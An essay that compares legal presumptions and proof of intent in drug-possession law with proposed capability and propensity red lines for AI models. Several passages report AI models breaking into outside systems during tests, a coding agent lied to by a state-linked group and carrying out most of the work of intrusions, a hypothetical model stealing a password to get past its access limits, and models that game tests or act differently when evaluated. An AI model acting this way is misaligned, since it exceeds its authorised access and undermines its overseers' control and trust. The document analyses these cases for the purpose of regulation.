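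The Australian surveys allow a rough version of this test. About 28% of the regular ecstasy users in the purchase sample had dealt for cash profit in the previous month. Suppose 28 of 100 users in New South Wales deal for profit, and all 28 hold more than the threshold. If 57% of the other 72 also exceed it, that adds about 41 people who don't deal for profit, and the presumption would be wrong more often than right. If only 3% do, as in the state where users were least at risk, it would be right more than nine times in ten. The real proportions could be quite different, because police don't search people at random and some of the 41 may share their pills. But the choice of threshold can clearly determine whether the presumption is reasonable.

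It also matters whether a court has to follow the presumption. In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), police found two handguns in the handbag of a 16-year-old girl who was in a car with three men. New York law presumed that everyone in a car possessed any gun found in it. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four, largely because the trial judge had told the jurors that they could reject the presumption even if the defendants offered no evidence against it.

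In *S v Bhulwana* (1995), South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down a mandatory statutory presumption that anyone with more than 115 g of cannabis was dealing in it unless he proved otherwise. It did so partly because it saw no logical connection between possessing that amount and dealing. A threshold therefore offers no protection unless someone can explain why it is set at that level.

The effect of a rebuttable presumption depends on what the defendant must do to rebut it. *Oakes* distinguishes three kinds. The defendant may need only to raise a reasonable doubt, or to produce enough evidence to put the presumed fact in question (an evidential burden), or to disprove it on the balance of probabilities (a legal burden). In *R v Lambert*, the House of Lords settled for an evidential burden, which can change the verdict. Suppose the jury thinks there is a 40% chance that a courier didn't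 know he was carrying drugs. He loses if he has a legal burden, but if he has only an evidential burden and has produced enough evidence to raise the issue, the jury must acquit him because it has a reasonable doubt.

Legislators must therefore choose between a legal burden, which helps prosecutors but leads to the conviction of people who may well be innocent, and an evidential burden, which is much fairer but may add so little that it isn't worth having, as Britain decided.

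### Presuming that a capable model is dangerous

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane and colleagues suggested an early version of this approach to AI. Developers would treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. They could still release the model, but would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that it would behave as intended. This works like a legal presumption, although the paper doesn't present it as one. Once testers establish the capability, the harmful purpose is assumed and the developer has to provide the reassurance.

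The developer could answer with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Similarly, a company applying to sell a new medicine has to show that it is safe and effective enough, and regulators can refuse it without proving that it is poisonous.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea to training. Starting that early makes sense because a model that can act on computer systems may do harm before release. The Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems did so during security tests, which a safety case covering only public release would not have addressed.

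In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. This argument already resembles a rebuttal of the presumption, but Anthropic itself decided whether it was good enough. In a drug case, the court decides whether to accept the defendant's explanation. A presumption against capable models would likewise need a regulator, or at least an independent reviewer, who could reject the developer's safety case.

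The courts' question about rational connection is harder to answer for AI than for drugs. A large quantity of cannabis is evidence of dealing because few people smoke that much. A model's skill at finding software flaws is much less clearly evidence of a propensity to exploit them. If anything, the skill mostly reflects how much the developer trained the model on code. A presumption that capable models are misaligned would probably fail the test in *Leary*.

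A presumption of misuse is much easier to defend than one of misalignment. Among millions of users, some will almost certainly want help with a crime, so a regulator hardly needs to presume it. It is less clear whether the developer's controls will stop them. It might therefore make sense to treat the two dangers separately, presuming misuse by default but justifying any presumption of misalignment on other grounds.

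The other grounds for the presumption would have to be about cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that holding back a harmless model costs $1 billion and releasing a dangerous one costs $100 billion. Releasing a model is then worthwhile only if the chance that it is dangerous is below about 1%. A regulator who is 95% sure that a model is harmless should still block its release. On these grounds, the presumption gives the developer the job of reducing the doubt and is not a prediction about the model.

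These figures also suggest that the developer's burden should be much heavier than any that criminal courts impose on defendants. Under section 29, a man with three pills succeeds if he shows that he probably wasn't going to supply them. A developer that met the same standard could leave almost a 50% chance that its model would cause a catastrophe. For less serious harms, such as ordinary fraud, a lighter burden would be reasonable, because the harm from wrongly approving a model is closer to the harm from wrongly stopping it.

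### Is it unfair to a company or a model?

Most legal objections to reversing the burden of proof are about fairness to the accused. A wrongly convicted drug user may go to prison and have a criminal record for life, while a company that fails to rebut a presumption loses sales and perhaps its lead over competitors. The company's losses matter, but they don't justify giving it the benefit of every reasonable doubt.

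A developer is also much better placed to rebut the presumption than most drug defendants are. Hughes and colleagues point out that the drug users closest to the thresholds are often unemployed and socially disadvantaged, and ask how such a person is supposed to prove that he had no intention to supply. He may have only his word. A large AI company has the training records and the model itself, and can run thousands of tests. It knows far more about the model than a regulator does, which is a good reason to make it produce the evidence.

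This argument is weaker for small developers. A university group that adapts a published model may have no records of the original training and no money for a long safety case. If the burden is the same for everyone, only the largest companies may be able to meet it, which would give them an advantage over competitors whose models are no more dangerous. The regulator could reduce the problem by exempting weaker models or by accepting tests the original developer has already run.

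Fairness matters more if the rule carries criminal penalties. An executive who faces prison for releasing a model has the same interest in the presumption of innocence as anyone else, and it would be wrong to convict her because she couldn't prove that a system nobody fully understands has no harmful propensity. A regulator could avoid this by using the presumption only to decide whether a company may train or release a model. Prosecutors who later charged somebody with a crime, such as lying in the safety case, would have to prove it in the usual way.

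A presumption probably couldn't be unfair to the model itself. Courts protect defendants because punishment hurts them, and it isn't clear that a model has interests that a delayed release would harm. If models do have interests, deleting or heavily retraining one on an unproven suspicion would be harder to justify than keeping it out of use.

Even if the presumption is fair to the company, it may still block a harmless model, and much of the loss would fall on people who would have benefited from it. Someone with a disease that the model might have helped to treat has done nothing to justify the delay. This is a reason to set a burden of proof that the developer of a safe model can meet. If no available test could persuade the regulator that a capable model lacks a harmful propensity, the rule would stop the same models as a ban based on capability alone.

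## How courts infer intent from circumstances

Supporters of deemed supply say prosecutors often can't prove purpose without a presumption, but English prosecutors have to prove it without one. Occasionally a defendant admits he was going to sell his drugs, or officers have watched him dealing. Otherwise the jury has to infer his plans from what he had with him. The three positions on AI red lines differ first on whether such inferences are reliable.

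### What dealers have and users don't

The Crown Prosecution Service lists facts from which a court may infer an intention to supply, and expects that a case will usually involve several of them. Each supports that inference because a drug user would have little reason to have the item.

Quantity is the most obvious evidence of intent. Drugs are expensive and holding them risks arrest, so someone who only wants to smoke cannabis has good reasons not to keep a kilogram of it. The amount that suggests an intent to supply depends on the drug. Fentanyl is about 50 times as potent as heroin, so a few days' supply for a heroin user might weigh as much as a dealer's entire stock of fentanyl. It also depends on where the drug came from, because someone who grows cannabis gets a whole harvest at once. In *R v Auton* (2011), one appellant had 1.7 kg of dried cannabis as well as growing plants, but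 he was sentenced for production alone. The Court of Appeal approved of letting the judge hear evidence and decide what the cannabis was for before passing sentence.

Purity is evidence of how close someone is to the source of a drug. Dealers tend to dilute, or cut, a drug as it changes hands so that they have more to sell. Someone with uncut cocaine is therefore probably close to the manufacturer or importer, which few users are. Having several drugs also suggests sale, because different customers want different drugs, although many users take more than one.

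Packaging is often better evidence than either. A user has no reason to divide his own cocaine into small portions and wrap each one in film, so the prosecution guidance calls the inference of sale "clear". But people also buy drugs already wrapped. Although the twenty small packages of crack cocaine in *R v Goldsmith* look like a dealer's stock, a heavy user who had just bought a batch might have something similar.

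Some equipment is stronger evidence of intent to supply than the drugs themselves. Cutting agents are strong evidence because few people would dilute drugs they plan to take themselves. Scales are weaker evidence, since cooks own them and a careful user may want to check that his dealer hasn't cheated him. The guidance discounts equipment that is consistent with normal domestic use. A roll of cling film in a kitchen drawer proves nothing, but fifty small squares of it beside a bag of cocaine are hard to explain as domestic use.

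Records of customers' telephone numbers and the amounts they want are probably the best evidence on the list, because a user doesn't need to write down other people's orders.

### Why cash is weaker evidence than it looks

Suppose police find 20 g of cannabis and £2,000 in a man's flat. The cash may have come from earlier drug sales, but it doesn't show whether he was going to sell the remaining 20 g or keep it for himself. This is the reasoning of *R v Batt* (1994), which the Crown Prosecution Service summarises as holding that money may be evidence of past supply but is not, on its own, evidence of an intention to supply in future.

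*R v Morris* (1995) allows the prosecution to use large sums of money, or a lifestyle that only dealing seems to explain, if this evidence helps to prove something in dispute. The two cases are compatible. Somebody who sold drugs last week is more likely than most people to be planning to sell some next week, so unexplained cash is some evidence of a future sale. If the man also has a bag of wraps and a list of orders, the cash helps to show that he is running a business rather than that he once made a sale. Courts rarely admit evidence of an extravagant lifestyle, which makes sense, since people can pay for an expensive car in many other ways, including by borrowing.

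### What the jury has to be sure of

*R v Steane* (1947) concerned a British actor who broadcast on German radio during the Second World War. He said he did it to protect his wife and children from the Gestapo. He was convicted of an offence that required an intention to assist the enemy, but the Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the conviction. Lord Goddard said that a defendant is entitled to an acquittal if the jurors "either think the intent did not exist or they are left in doubt". Jurors who think a man only probably intended to sell his cannabis must therefore acquit him of possession with intent to supply.

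*Guilt from circumstance* (Smith, 2019) quotes a related warning from Lord Normand in *Teper v R* (1952). He warned that people can fabricate circumstantial evidence, as in the Book of Genesis, where Joseph has his silver cup hidden in Benjamin's sack and Benjamin's brothers wrongly assume that he stole it. He added that a court must be sure that no other circumstance weakens or destroys the inference of guilt. For example, scales in a man's kitchen are weaker evidence that he intends to supply drugs if he bakes.

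New Zealand judges can take jurors through the issues with a written list of questions, called a question trail. The Courts of New Zealand's *Possession of drugs for the purpose of supply* is a sample for cases in which the prosecution doesn't rely on a presumption. Its imaginary defendant, Mr Smith, is accused over some cannabis in plastic bags. The jurors have to ask whether they are sure of four things:

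1. The substance was cannabis.
2. Mr Smith possessed it. He must have known where it was and that it was cannabis, and have had control of it and intended to exercise that control.
3. He knew that cannabis was a controlled drug, or was reckless about whether it was. The judge puts this question only if the defendant has pointed to some evidence on the point.
4. He had the cannabis for the purpose of supplying some or all of it.

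If the jurors are unsure of any one of these, they must find the defendant not guilty. The trail separates the question of purpose from the question of possession, so jurors are less likely to let disgust at the drugs decide both. But the hardest part is deciding how much a set of scales or a bundle of wraps should affect their answer to the fourth question, and the trail offers no guidance on that.

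The words "some or all" also mean that Mr Smith is guilty if he planned to smoke nearly everything himself and give a little to a friend. In England, if two people buy drugs together and one hands over the other's share, he has technically supplied drugs, but the Crown Prosecution Service considers a supply charge undesirable.

### How much two facts can prove

An invented example shows how well the indicators distinguish dealers from users. Police find drugs on 4,000 people, of whom 400 (10%) are dealers and 3,600 are users. They find a large quantity on 80% of the dealers and 15% of the users, and scales on 60% of the dealers and 5% of the users.

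A large quantity alone is poor evidence of dealing. There are so many more users than dealers that 540 users have a large quantity, compared with 320 dealers, so only 37% of the people with a large quantity are dealers. If having scales is independent of having a large quantity within each group, 192 dealers and 27 users have both, so 88% of the people with both are dealers.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds that a person is a dealer start at 1 to 9. A large quantity is 5.3 times as common among dealers as among users (80% divided by 15%), and scales are 12 times as common (60% divided by 5%). Multiplying 1/9 by 5.3 and then by 12 gives odds of about 7 to 1, or a probability of 88%.

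The second multiplication is valid only if owning scales is independent of having a large quantity. In reality, users with a large quantity are probably more likely to own scales, because somebody who buys three months' supply has more reason to weigh it than somebody who buys a gram. The table keeps the share of all users who own scales at 5% but varies how many of those owners have a large quantity.

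| What police find | Dealers | Users | Share who are dealers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any drugs | 400 | 3,600 | 10% |
| A large quantity | 320 | 540 | 37% |
| A large quantity and scales, if the two are independent | 192 | 27 | 88% |
| The same, if 20% of users with a large quantity own scales | 192 | 108 | 64% |
| The same, if every user who owns scales has a large quantity | 192 | 180 | 52% |
| A large quantity but no scales, if the two are independent | 128 | 513 | 20% |

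In the fifth row, the scales are little more than another sign that the person buys in bulk, and a jury that treated them as separate evidence would badly overestimate the case against him. Dependence between the two facts can also help the prosecution. If users who own scales mostly use them to ration tiny amounts, hardly any user will have both scales and a large quantity, and the two facts together will support a probability above 88%.

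Even 88% is too low for a conviction. One in eight people with both items is a user, and few would call that proof beyond reasonable doubt, although English law doesn't attach a percentage to the phrase. Convicting everyone with both items would also miss 208 of the 400 dealers. Prosecutors therefore look for a third or fourth fact, preferably one whose innocent explanation has nothing to do with buying in bulk, so a message from a customer helps much more than a second set of scales.

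The last row shows that what police don't find is also evidence. Finding no scales on a man with a large quantity lowers the chance that he is a dealer from 37% to 20%. An investigator who records only the incriminating items will consistently overstate that chance.

### Experts on what most couriers know

The calculation assumes that 10% of people found with drugs are dealers. In a real trial nobody knows that figure, but prosecutors may call an expert to say what people in the defendant's position usually know or intend. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the limits of such testimony in *Diaz v. United States* (2024).

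Delilah Diaz drove from Mexico to the American border in August 2020. An officer who tried to roll down one of her rear windows heard a crunching sound in the door, and a search turned up 56 packages of methamphetamine weighing just over 54 pounds. Diaz said she knew nothing about them and that the car belonged to her boyfriend. But she had met him only two or three times, and she didn't know his phone number or where he lived. She also had a second phone, which she said was locked and came from a friend she didn't want to name. Prosecutors charged her with importing the drugs, so they had to prove that she knew she was carrying them.

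Prosecutors called Andrew Flood, a Homeland Security agent who hadn't worked on the case. He testified that "in most circumstances, the driver knows", because an organisation that uses an unwitting courier may never get its drugs back. On cross-examination, he accepted that organisations sometimes take that risk. The jury convicted Diaz and the judge sentenced her to seven years in prison.

Diaz's appeal relied on Federal Rule of Evidence 704(b), which bars experts in criminal trials from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state the crime requires. Congress adopted the rule after opposing experts argued over John Hinckley's sanity at his trial for shooting President Reagan. The U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that Flood had not broken the rule. If he had said that all couriers know they are carrying drugs, he would in effect have been giving an opinion about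 Diaz. He said only that most do, so the jury still had to decide whether she was one of them.

Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought this distinction was meaningless. Everybody agreed that Flood couldn't have said that Diaz "most likely knew", and Gorsuch asked why it was any better to say that most people in her position know. He also asked what the court would do with an expert who put the figure at 99%. He pointed out that government agents used to testify that every courier knows, and stopped only after too many unwitting couriers came to light. His most damaging point was that this kind of expertise may be circular. If an agent's testimony helps convict a courier who didn't know, her conviction becomes part of the experience he relies on at the next trial.

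The majority perhaps had the better reading of the rule, but Gorsuch had the better argument about evidence. Information about what most couriers know is relevant, for the same reason that the 10% figure matters in the invented example, but it is useful only if somebody has measured it. Flood gave no count, and "most" could mean 55% or 99%. Justice Jackson, who agreed with the majority, noted that defendants can call such experts too, and that judges can exclude testimony that is unreliable or unfairly prejudicial. Those other rules may matter more than Rule 704(b).

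Gorsuch also thought the prosecution hadn't needed Flood's testimony, because it could point to the value of the drugs, about $368,550, and the holes in Diaz's story. After her conviction, Diaz admitted that the boyfriend didn't exist, so the ordinary circumstantial evidence had pointed in the right direction.

### Limits on using past misconduct

Diaz also admitted after the trial that she had smuggled drugs before. That would have been powerful evidence against her, but courts are wary of letting juries hear about a defendant's past. In American federal courts, prosecutors may not use an earlier crime to argue that the defendant has a bad character and acted in keeping with it, but Rule 404(b) lets them use it for other purposes, such as proving knowledge or intent. An earlier smuggling trip could help to show that Diaz knew what she was doing, although jurors may find it hard to consider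 her knowledge without also thinking that she is a habitual smuggler.

English law is more open about relying on propensity. Under the *Criminal Justice Act 2003*, the prosecution may use previous misconduct to show that the defendant has a propensity to commit crimes of the kind charged, unless doing so would make the trial too unfair. In *R v Hanson* (2005), the Court of Appeal warned that a single previous conviction often won't show a propensity, and that juries should not convict solely or mainly because of a defendant's record.

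The invented example shows why a record is relevant and also dangerous. Among people with a previous conviction for dealing, perhaps 30% of those found with drugs are dealing again, rather than 10%. The same large quantity would then give a 70% chance that the person is a dealer, up from 37%. If scales were also found, and the two pieces of evidence were independent, the chance would be 96%. A man who has given up dealing but still takes drugs would be at serious risk of a wrongful conviction, and could do little to reduce that risk because he can't change his record.

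If police search people with records more often, they will find more drugs on them than on equally guilty people they don't search, and the new convictions will seem to justify the searches. An AI red line that requires both capability and harmful propensity would make propensity part of the test, so the restrictions courts place on evidence of propensity are relevant to its design.

### Judging whether a side effect is intentional

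Jurors have to interpret the evidence, and experiments suggest that moral disapproval affects what people call intentional. *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) describes a company chairman who approves a new programme that will increase profits. He hears that it will also harm the environment in one version of the story and help it in the other. In both, he says he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants the money. The programme goes ahead and has the predicted effect.

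Among the people who read the first version, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally. His attitude was the same in both, so the difference seems to come from whether the side effect was bad. Knobe got similar results with another pair of stories, and later studies have repeatedly found the same pattern. Philosophers still disagree about the explanation. Some think the concept of intention is partly moral, while others attribute the difference to details of the stories.

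This finding matters for offences where a defendant foresees harm but doesn't want it. The woman who keeps a machete for her brother and is indifferent to his plans is in much the same position as the chairman. The new English knife offence requires an intent to enable violence, and many jurors would probably say she had that intent because the violence is so bad. Whether that is a mistake depends on what Parliament meant by intent, but jurors who reasoned this way would be judging the harm as much as her state of mind.

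Knobe's experiment is less worrying for an ordinary drug case because a dealer aims to hand over the drugs, so the sale isn't a side effect. Knobe's readers also knew what the chairman was thinking, while jurors in a drug case have to infer what the defendant was thinking.

### Sorting mental states

In *Sorting Guilty Minds*, Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) tested whether ordinary people can apply the mental-state categories of American criminal law. They wrote 30 basic stories about a man called John who causes harm, with five versions of each. In one story, he drops wooden planks on a bicycle trail and two cyclists crash. Only the middle sentence changed, to show whether John wanted the crash, knew that it was practically certain, took a serious risk of it, was careless, or wasn't to blame. Nine criminal law professors checked the stories and identified the intended mental state 84%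 of the time.

In the main sorting experiment, 201 people each read 30 of the stories with the legal definitions in front of them and chose the category that fitted John best. Guessing would have been right about 20% of the time.

| John's state of mind | What it means | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | He is trying to cause the harm | 78% |
| Knowing | He is aware that the harm is practically certain | 50% |
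| Reckless | He consciously ignores a substantial and unjustified risk | 40% |
| Negligent | He fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would notice | 48% |
| Blameless | None of these | 88% |

For possession with intent, the first row matters most, and it is fairly encouraging because people recognise purpose far better than knowledge or recklessness. But participants still got purpose wrong more than a fifth of the time, even though the stories described John's purpose explicitly, with phrases such as "decides to" or "wants to". Shen and colleagues point out that no witness at a real trial says that the defendant was "consciously aware of a substantial risk". Jurors have to infer the mental state from conduct, which is surely harder. However, the participants answered alone and online, while jurors discuss the case together and may correct some mistakes.

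Other participants rated how much punishment John deserved, from 0 to 9. They punished purposeful harm most, and negligent harm more than blameless harm, as the law does. But they made no consistent distinction between knowing and reckless harm. Ratings for the two differed significantly in only six of the 30 stories, and in one of those six, reckless harm was punished more. Reading the legal definitions didn't help, nor did practice at sorting. Repeating two of the experiments three months later gave much the same results.

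Such a mistake can add many years to a defendant's sentence. At the time of the study, a knowing killing in Colorado carried a mandatory 16 to 48 years in prison, while a reckless one carried two to six years and could result in probation.

Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions. Shen and colleagues describe one in which the only distinction 46 students could reliably make was between intentional and negligent harm, and another in which people's punishments followed the law's ranking of mental states. A third study was closer to a jury's task because it left the defendant's state of mind ambiguous. After reading the same stories, students in Beijing attributed more blameworthy mental states to him than students at Harvard and Berkeley did. If that holds for real juries, a conviction could depend partly on the jurors' backgrounds.

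The confusion between knowledge and recklessness might affect a case like that of Diaz. A driver who suspects that her car contains drugs and decides not to look may be reckless without knowing what she is carrying, and a charge that requires knowledge should usually fail unless she deliberately avoided finding out. The 2011 experiments can't settle whether jurors would see the difference, because they covered only knowledge of what an action will cause, not knowledge of an existing fact such as what is inside a car door. But *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018) found that people tend to think recklessness is enough for punishment where legislatures and courts usually require knowledge. Jurors who share that view may convict the driver even if they understand the judge's instructions.

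## Whose purpose counts when the thing possessed can act

Drugs and knives have no purposes, so the relevant purpose in possession law is that of the person who holds them. An AI model, however, can carry out the harmful act itself, and the purpose behind that act might belong to the person using the model, the company that built it or, arguably, the model. People who disagree about AI red lines therefore disagree about both whose purpose matters and whether anyone can prove it.

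### One break-in, three purposes

Suppose a hospital gives an AI model access to part of its computer network, and the model breaks into the rest and copies 50,000 patient records.

The purpose that counts might be the user's. A blackmailer has told the model that the hospital hired him to test its defences, and the model does what such a test would involve. The law has long held people responsible for crimes they get somebody blameless to commit. If a man sends a small child to steal, he is the thief and the child is his innocent agent. Possession law can also look to the user's purpose. Under section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by obtaining an article, which can be a program, intending to use it for hacking. This closely resembles possessing cannabis with intent to supply it. However, it is doubtful whether someone who only rents access to a model on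 a company's servers has "obtained" an article.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state told the company's coding agent that the group was doing defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work in attacks on about thirty organisations, a few of which succeeded. The harmful purpose was entirely the group's, but the attacks also depended on how readily the model helped people who lied to it. A regulator can't inspect the purposes of millions of users, so in practice it would have to test how readily the model helps such people.

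The purpose might instead be the developer's. Here an honest technician asks the model to tidy up some old backups. The developer sells stolen medical data and has trained the model to copy patient records whenever it can reach them. The technician and the model are both innocent agents, and the best evidence of purpose is in the training data. Section 3A also covers this developer, because it applies to anyone who makes or adapts an article intending it to be used for hacking.

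The same section covers anyone who supplies an article believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. Read literally, that could apply to the developer of almost any strong coding model, since a company with 100 million users must expect some of them to be dishonest. A red line based on the developer's purpose would need to require more than an expectation that someone will misuse the model.

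In the hardest version, nobody wants the records. The technician asks for a copy of a test database. The model has no password for it, so it finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it to reach the database through the live network, copying the records on the way. No possession offence fits, because the technician and the developer have no harmful intent and the law doesn't recognise the model as a person who could have any.

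In a similar case, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI believed was an isolated test environment. Much of the press said they had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this description shifts responsibility away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They argue that the models did what they were told to do, which was to find complex paths through a computer system.

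They are right about who deserves the blame, but that doesn't make the models' own tendencies unimportant. A model that takes any route it finds will probably do so again for the next operator who forgets to set a boundary. If two models receive the same careless instructions and only one stops to ask permission, the operator's carelessness can't explain the difference.

The law has long dealt with animals as property that can act by itself. As Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency*, someone injured by an animal sues its owner or keeper, because the animal is property and can't be a defendant. American courts generally hold a tiger's owner liable for the injuries it causes, however careful the owner was. A dog's owner is liable regardless of care only if he knew, or had reason to know, that the dog had dangerous tendencies abnormal for dogs, and those tendencies caused the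 injury.

The dog rule is probably the closest thing in existing law to a combined line. It depends on the tendencies of the particular animal and doesn't require proof that the dog intended anything. It applies only after an injury, but English magistrates can act earlier under the *Dogs Act 1871*. If a dangerous dog isn't under proper control, they can order the owner to control it or order the dog destroyed. The comparison is weak on the word "abnormal", because people have kept dogs for thousands of years and know roughly how often an ordinary one bites, but nobody has established an ordinary rate of break-ins for an AI model.

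### A model built for abuse images

Parliament has already made it a crime to possess one kind of AI model, although the offence was not yet in force when the official text was last updated in August. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds sections 46A to 46C to the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*. The new sections prohibit making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the new sections can cover someone who sells access to a model without handing over a copy.

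The prosecution doesn't have to prove what the possessor wanted the model for. A man who downloads one out of curiosity and never generates an image commits the offence unless he can prove a defence. One defence is that he was sent the model without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Another is that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Other defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. If a company commits the offence, a director who consented to it or deliberately ignored it can be guilty too.

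In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The offence targets people who further train an ordinary model on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks such images, found a web page linking to models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims.

Section 46A contains no general exemption for developers, however. They are protected by the requirement that somebody made or adapted the model to produce abuse images. An ordinary image model doesn't meet that requirement, even if a determined user can get round its filters. Possessing one model could therefore be a crime when possessing another that produces identical images is not, so the offence doesn't set a capability threshold. Its link to purpose is still weaker than in section 5(3) of the *Misuse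 of Drugs Act 1971*, because the purpose need not be the holder's.

The government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists offences of making, adapting and supplying "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people, but doesn't mention possessing them. So the purpose that counts is more clearly that of the people who make and sell the tools.

Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, section 72 takes effect on a day that the Secretary of State chooses by regulations, not at Royal Assent. The Act's August text still marked section 72 as prospective.

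A similar rule for hacking would cover a developer who trained a model to steal patient records, but not a model that goes through the live network because that is the quickest route to a database, since nobody made or adapted the model for that. It also wouldn't cover harmful tendencies that appear by accident, as when training GPT-4o on insecure code led it to suggest enslaving humans. To cover those cases, a red line would have to depend on something like a purpose in the model itself.

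### Defining intent for a machine

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, use the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition of intention. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if he wants the result, believes that the act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This definition doesn't require a plan, so Ashton and Franklin argue that even a simple AI agent can have intentions. Their example is an agent that learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, then looks up its next action without predicting the consequences. Similarly, a driver who brakes at a red light out of habit intends to stop, even if she hasn't thought about it.

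Criminal law only partly supports this argument. A person who acts while asleep can sometimes rely on automatism, a defence for people who were unaware of what they were doing, and Ashton and Franklin accept that an agent which merely reacts might be in the same position. But someone who kills after losing his temper has hardly deliberated, and provocation traditionally reduced his guilt without removing it.

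The difficult part of Duff's definition is "wants". An agent's reward function, the rule that scores its actions during training, can't show what the agent ends up wanting, because different aims can earn the same reward. For example, a model rewarded for repairing programs may have learned to repair them, or merely to make the tests pass.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2022) separately defines the kinds of intent that lawyers distinguish. An algorithm may aim at a result directly, or bring about one result as a means to another. It may also foresee a side effect as practically certain, which lawyers call oblique intent. Finally, it may have ulterior intent, the kind that possession-with-intent offences require.

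The most precise account is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, an agent does something in order to affect an outcome if it would have had no reason to do it had the outcome been going to turn out that way regardless. Suppose the agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might work and a utility, or value, to each way things might turn out. Write EU(a) for the expected utility of doing a. The agent intends to affect the outcome O by doing a if there is an alternative action, b, for which

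EU(a) ≤ EU(b, with O fixed at the value it would have had under a)

If O is a group of outcomes, no smaller part of the group may satisfy the inequality by itself, so that irrelevant outcomes do not count as intended merely because they are grouped with relevant ones. The agent intends a particular value of O if it intends to affect O, that value is possible, and no other possible value would be better from the agent's point of view.

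The model that needs a test database can steal the administrator's password or ask for permission, but nobody is there to answer today. Delivering the database is worth 10 to the model, and the effort of stealing the password subtracts 1. Stealing the password gives the model access to the live network. That access lets it deliver the database but also exposes patient records, which the model doesn't value either way. Stealing is therefore worth 9 and asking is worth 0. To apply the definition, we work out what asking would be worth if each result of the theft were going to happen anyway.

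| Result that would happen anyway | Value of asking | Is that at least 9? | Does the model intend the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gets access to the live network | 10 | Yes | Yes, as a means |
| The model delivers the database | 10 | Yes | Yes, as its goal |
| The patient records are exposed | 0 | No | No |

The model intends to enter the network without permission, but it doesn't intend to expose the records. It would cross a red line against intentional unauthorised access but not one against intentionally exposing patient data, although the same theft caused both the access and the exposure.

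That result seems too lenient on the model. The chairman in Knobe's experiment was just as indifferent to the environment, and most people thought he had harmed it intentionally. In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords held that a jury may find that a defendant intended a result if it was virtually certain and he knew it was. Ashton's definition of oblique intent applies much the same test to algorithms. A drafter who used it could count the exposure as intended, but would need evidence that the model had predicted it.

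The larger problem is that the utilities in the example are invented, and nobody can read a language model's utilities directly from its weights. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) uses a related definition but also shows how to infer intentions from behaviour, including that of language models. Testers guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent still acts as before. In the hospital, they could give the model a working password at the start. If it stops stealing passwords, it was probably stealing them to get access. If it keeps collecting passwords it doesn't need, it has some other reason, and the testers should be much more worried.

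### Should the law look for machine intent at all?

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think it shouldn't. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), they argue that AI programs have no intentions but do create risks, so the law should use objective standards to judge the people and companies responsible for them. Such standards include a duty of reasonable care and strict liability, which applies regardless of fault. The law can also presume that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. A court in the hospital case would then ask whether a careful developer would have released a model that uses any password it finds, and the model's own purpose would be irrelevant.

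This works well for the break-in that nobody wanted, but less well for wrongs that are defined partly by intent. Ashton and Franklin give the example of deception, which is ordinarily understood to involve making a false statement, knowing it is false and intending somebody to believe it. Without the knowledge and the intention, a rule against AI models that deceive their operators would cover every factual mistake. Ashton and Franklin also mention competition law, which often prohibits conduct intended to drive a rival out of business. A low price may be legal if the seller has a different reason for it.

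Two proposals from 2026 try to keep some role for intent without claiming that a model has a mind. Mukherjee and Chang treat a model's "goal-directedness" as evidence of what the people behind it intended. A reward function written to get round copyright protection would be direct evidence that the developer intended to infringe. An instruction to maximise user engagement whatever the consequences might show only recklessness or negligence.

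One comparison between a model's goals and a company's policies relies partly on *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), in which a US court added together what different employees knew to establish what the bank knew. But knowledge is easier to add up than intention. If one employee knows the date of a payment and another knows the amount, the bank can fairly be said to know both, but if both employees have innocent aims, combining those aims doesn't give the bank a guilty one.

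The approach is most useful against a developer who trained a model to steal records. When nobody chose the harmful goal, Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer can't call an outcome unforeseeable if its own system could predict it. Safety test results would be even better evidence. A company that found a 3% break-in rate, released the model anyway and told nobody would struggle to deny that it knew about the risk.

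*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes scoring the system instead of its developer. Evaluators would rate it from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition (acting without being prompted), temporal commitment (sticking to a goal over time) and coherence. The average would place the system at one of five levels, with closer oversight at the higher ones. Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that nobody has validated the test and that a system might behave differently while being scored.

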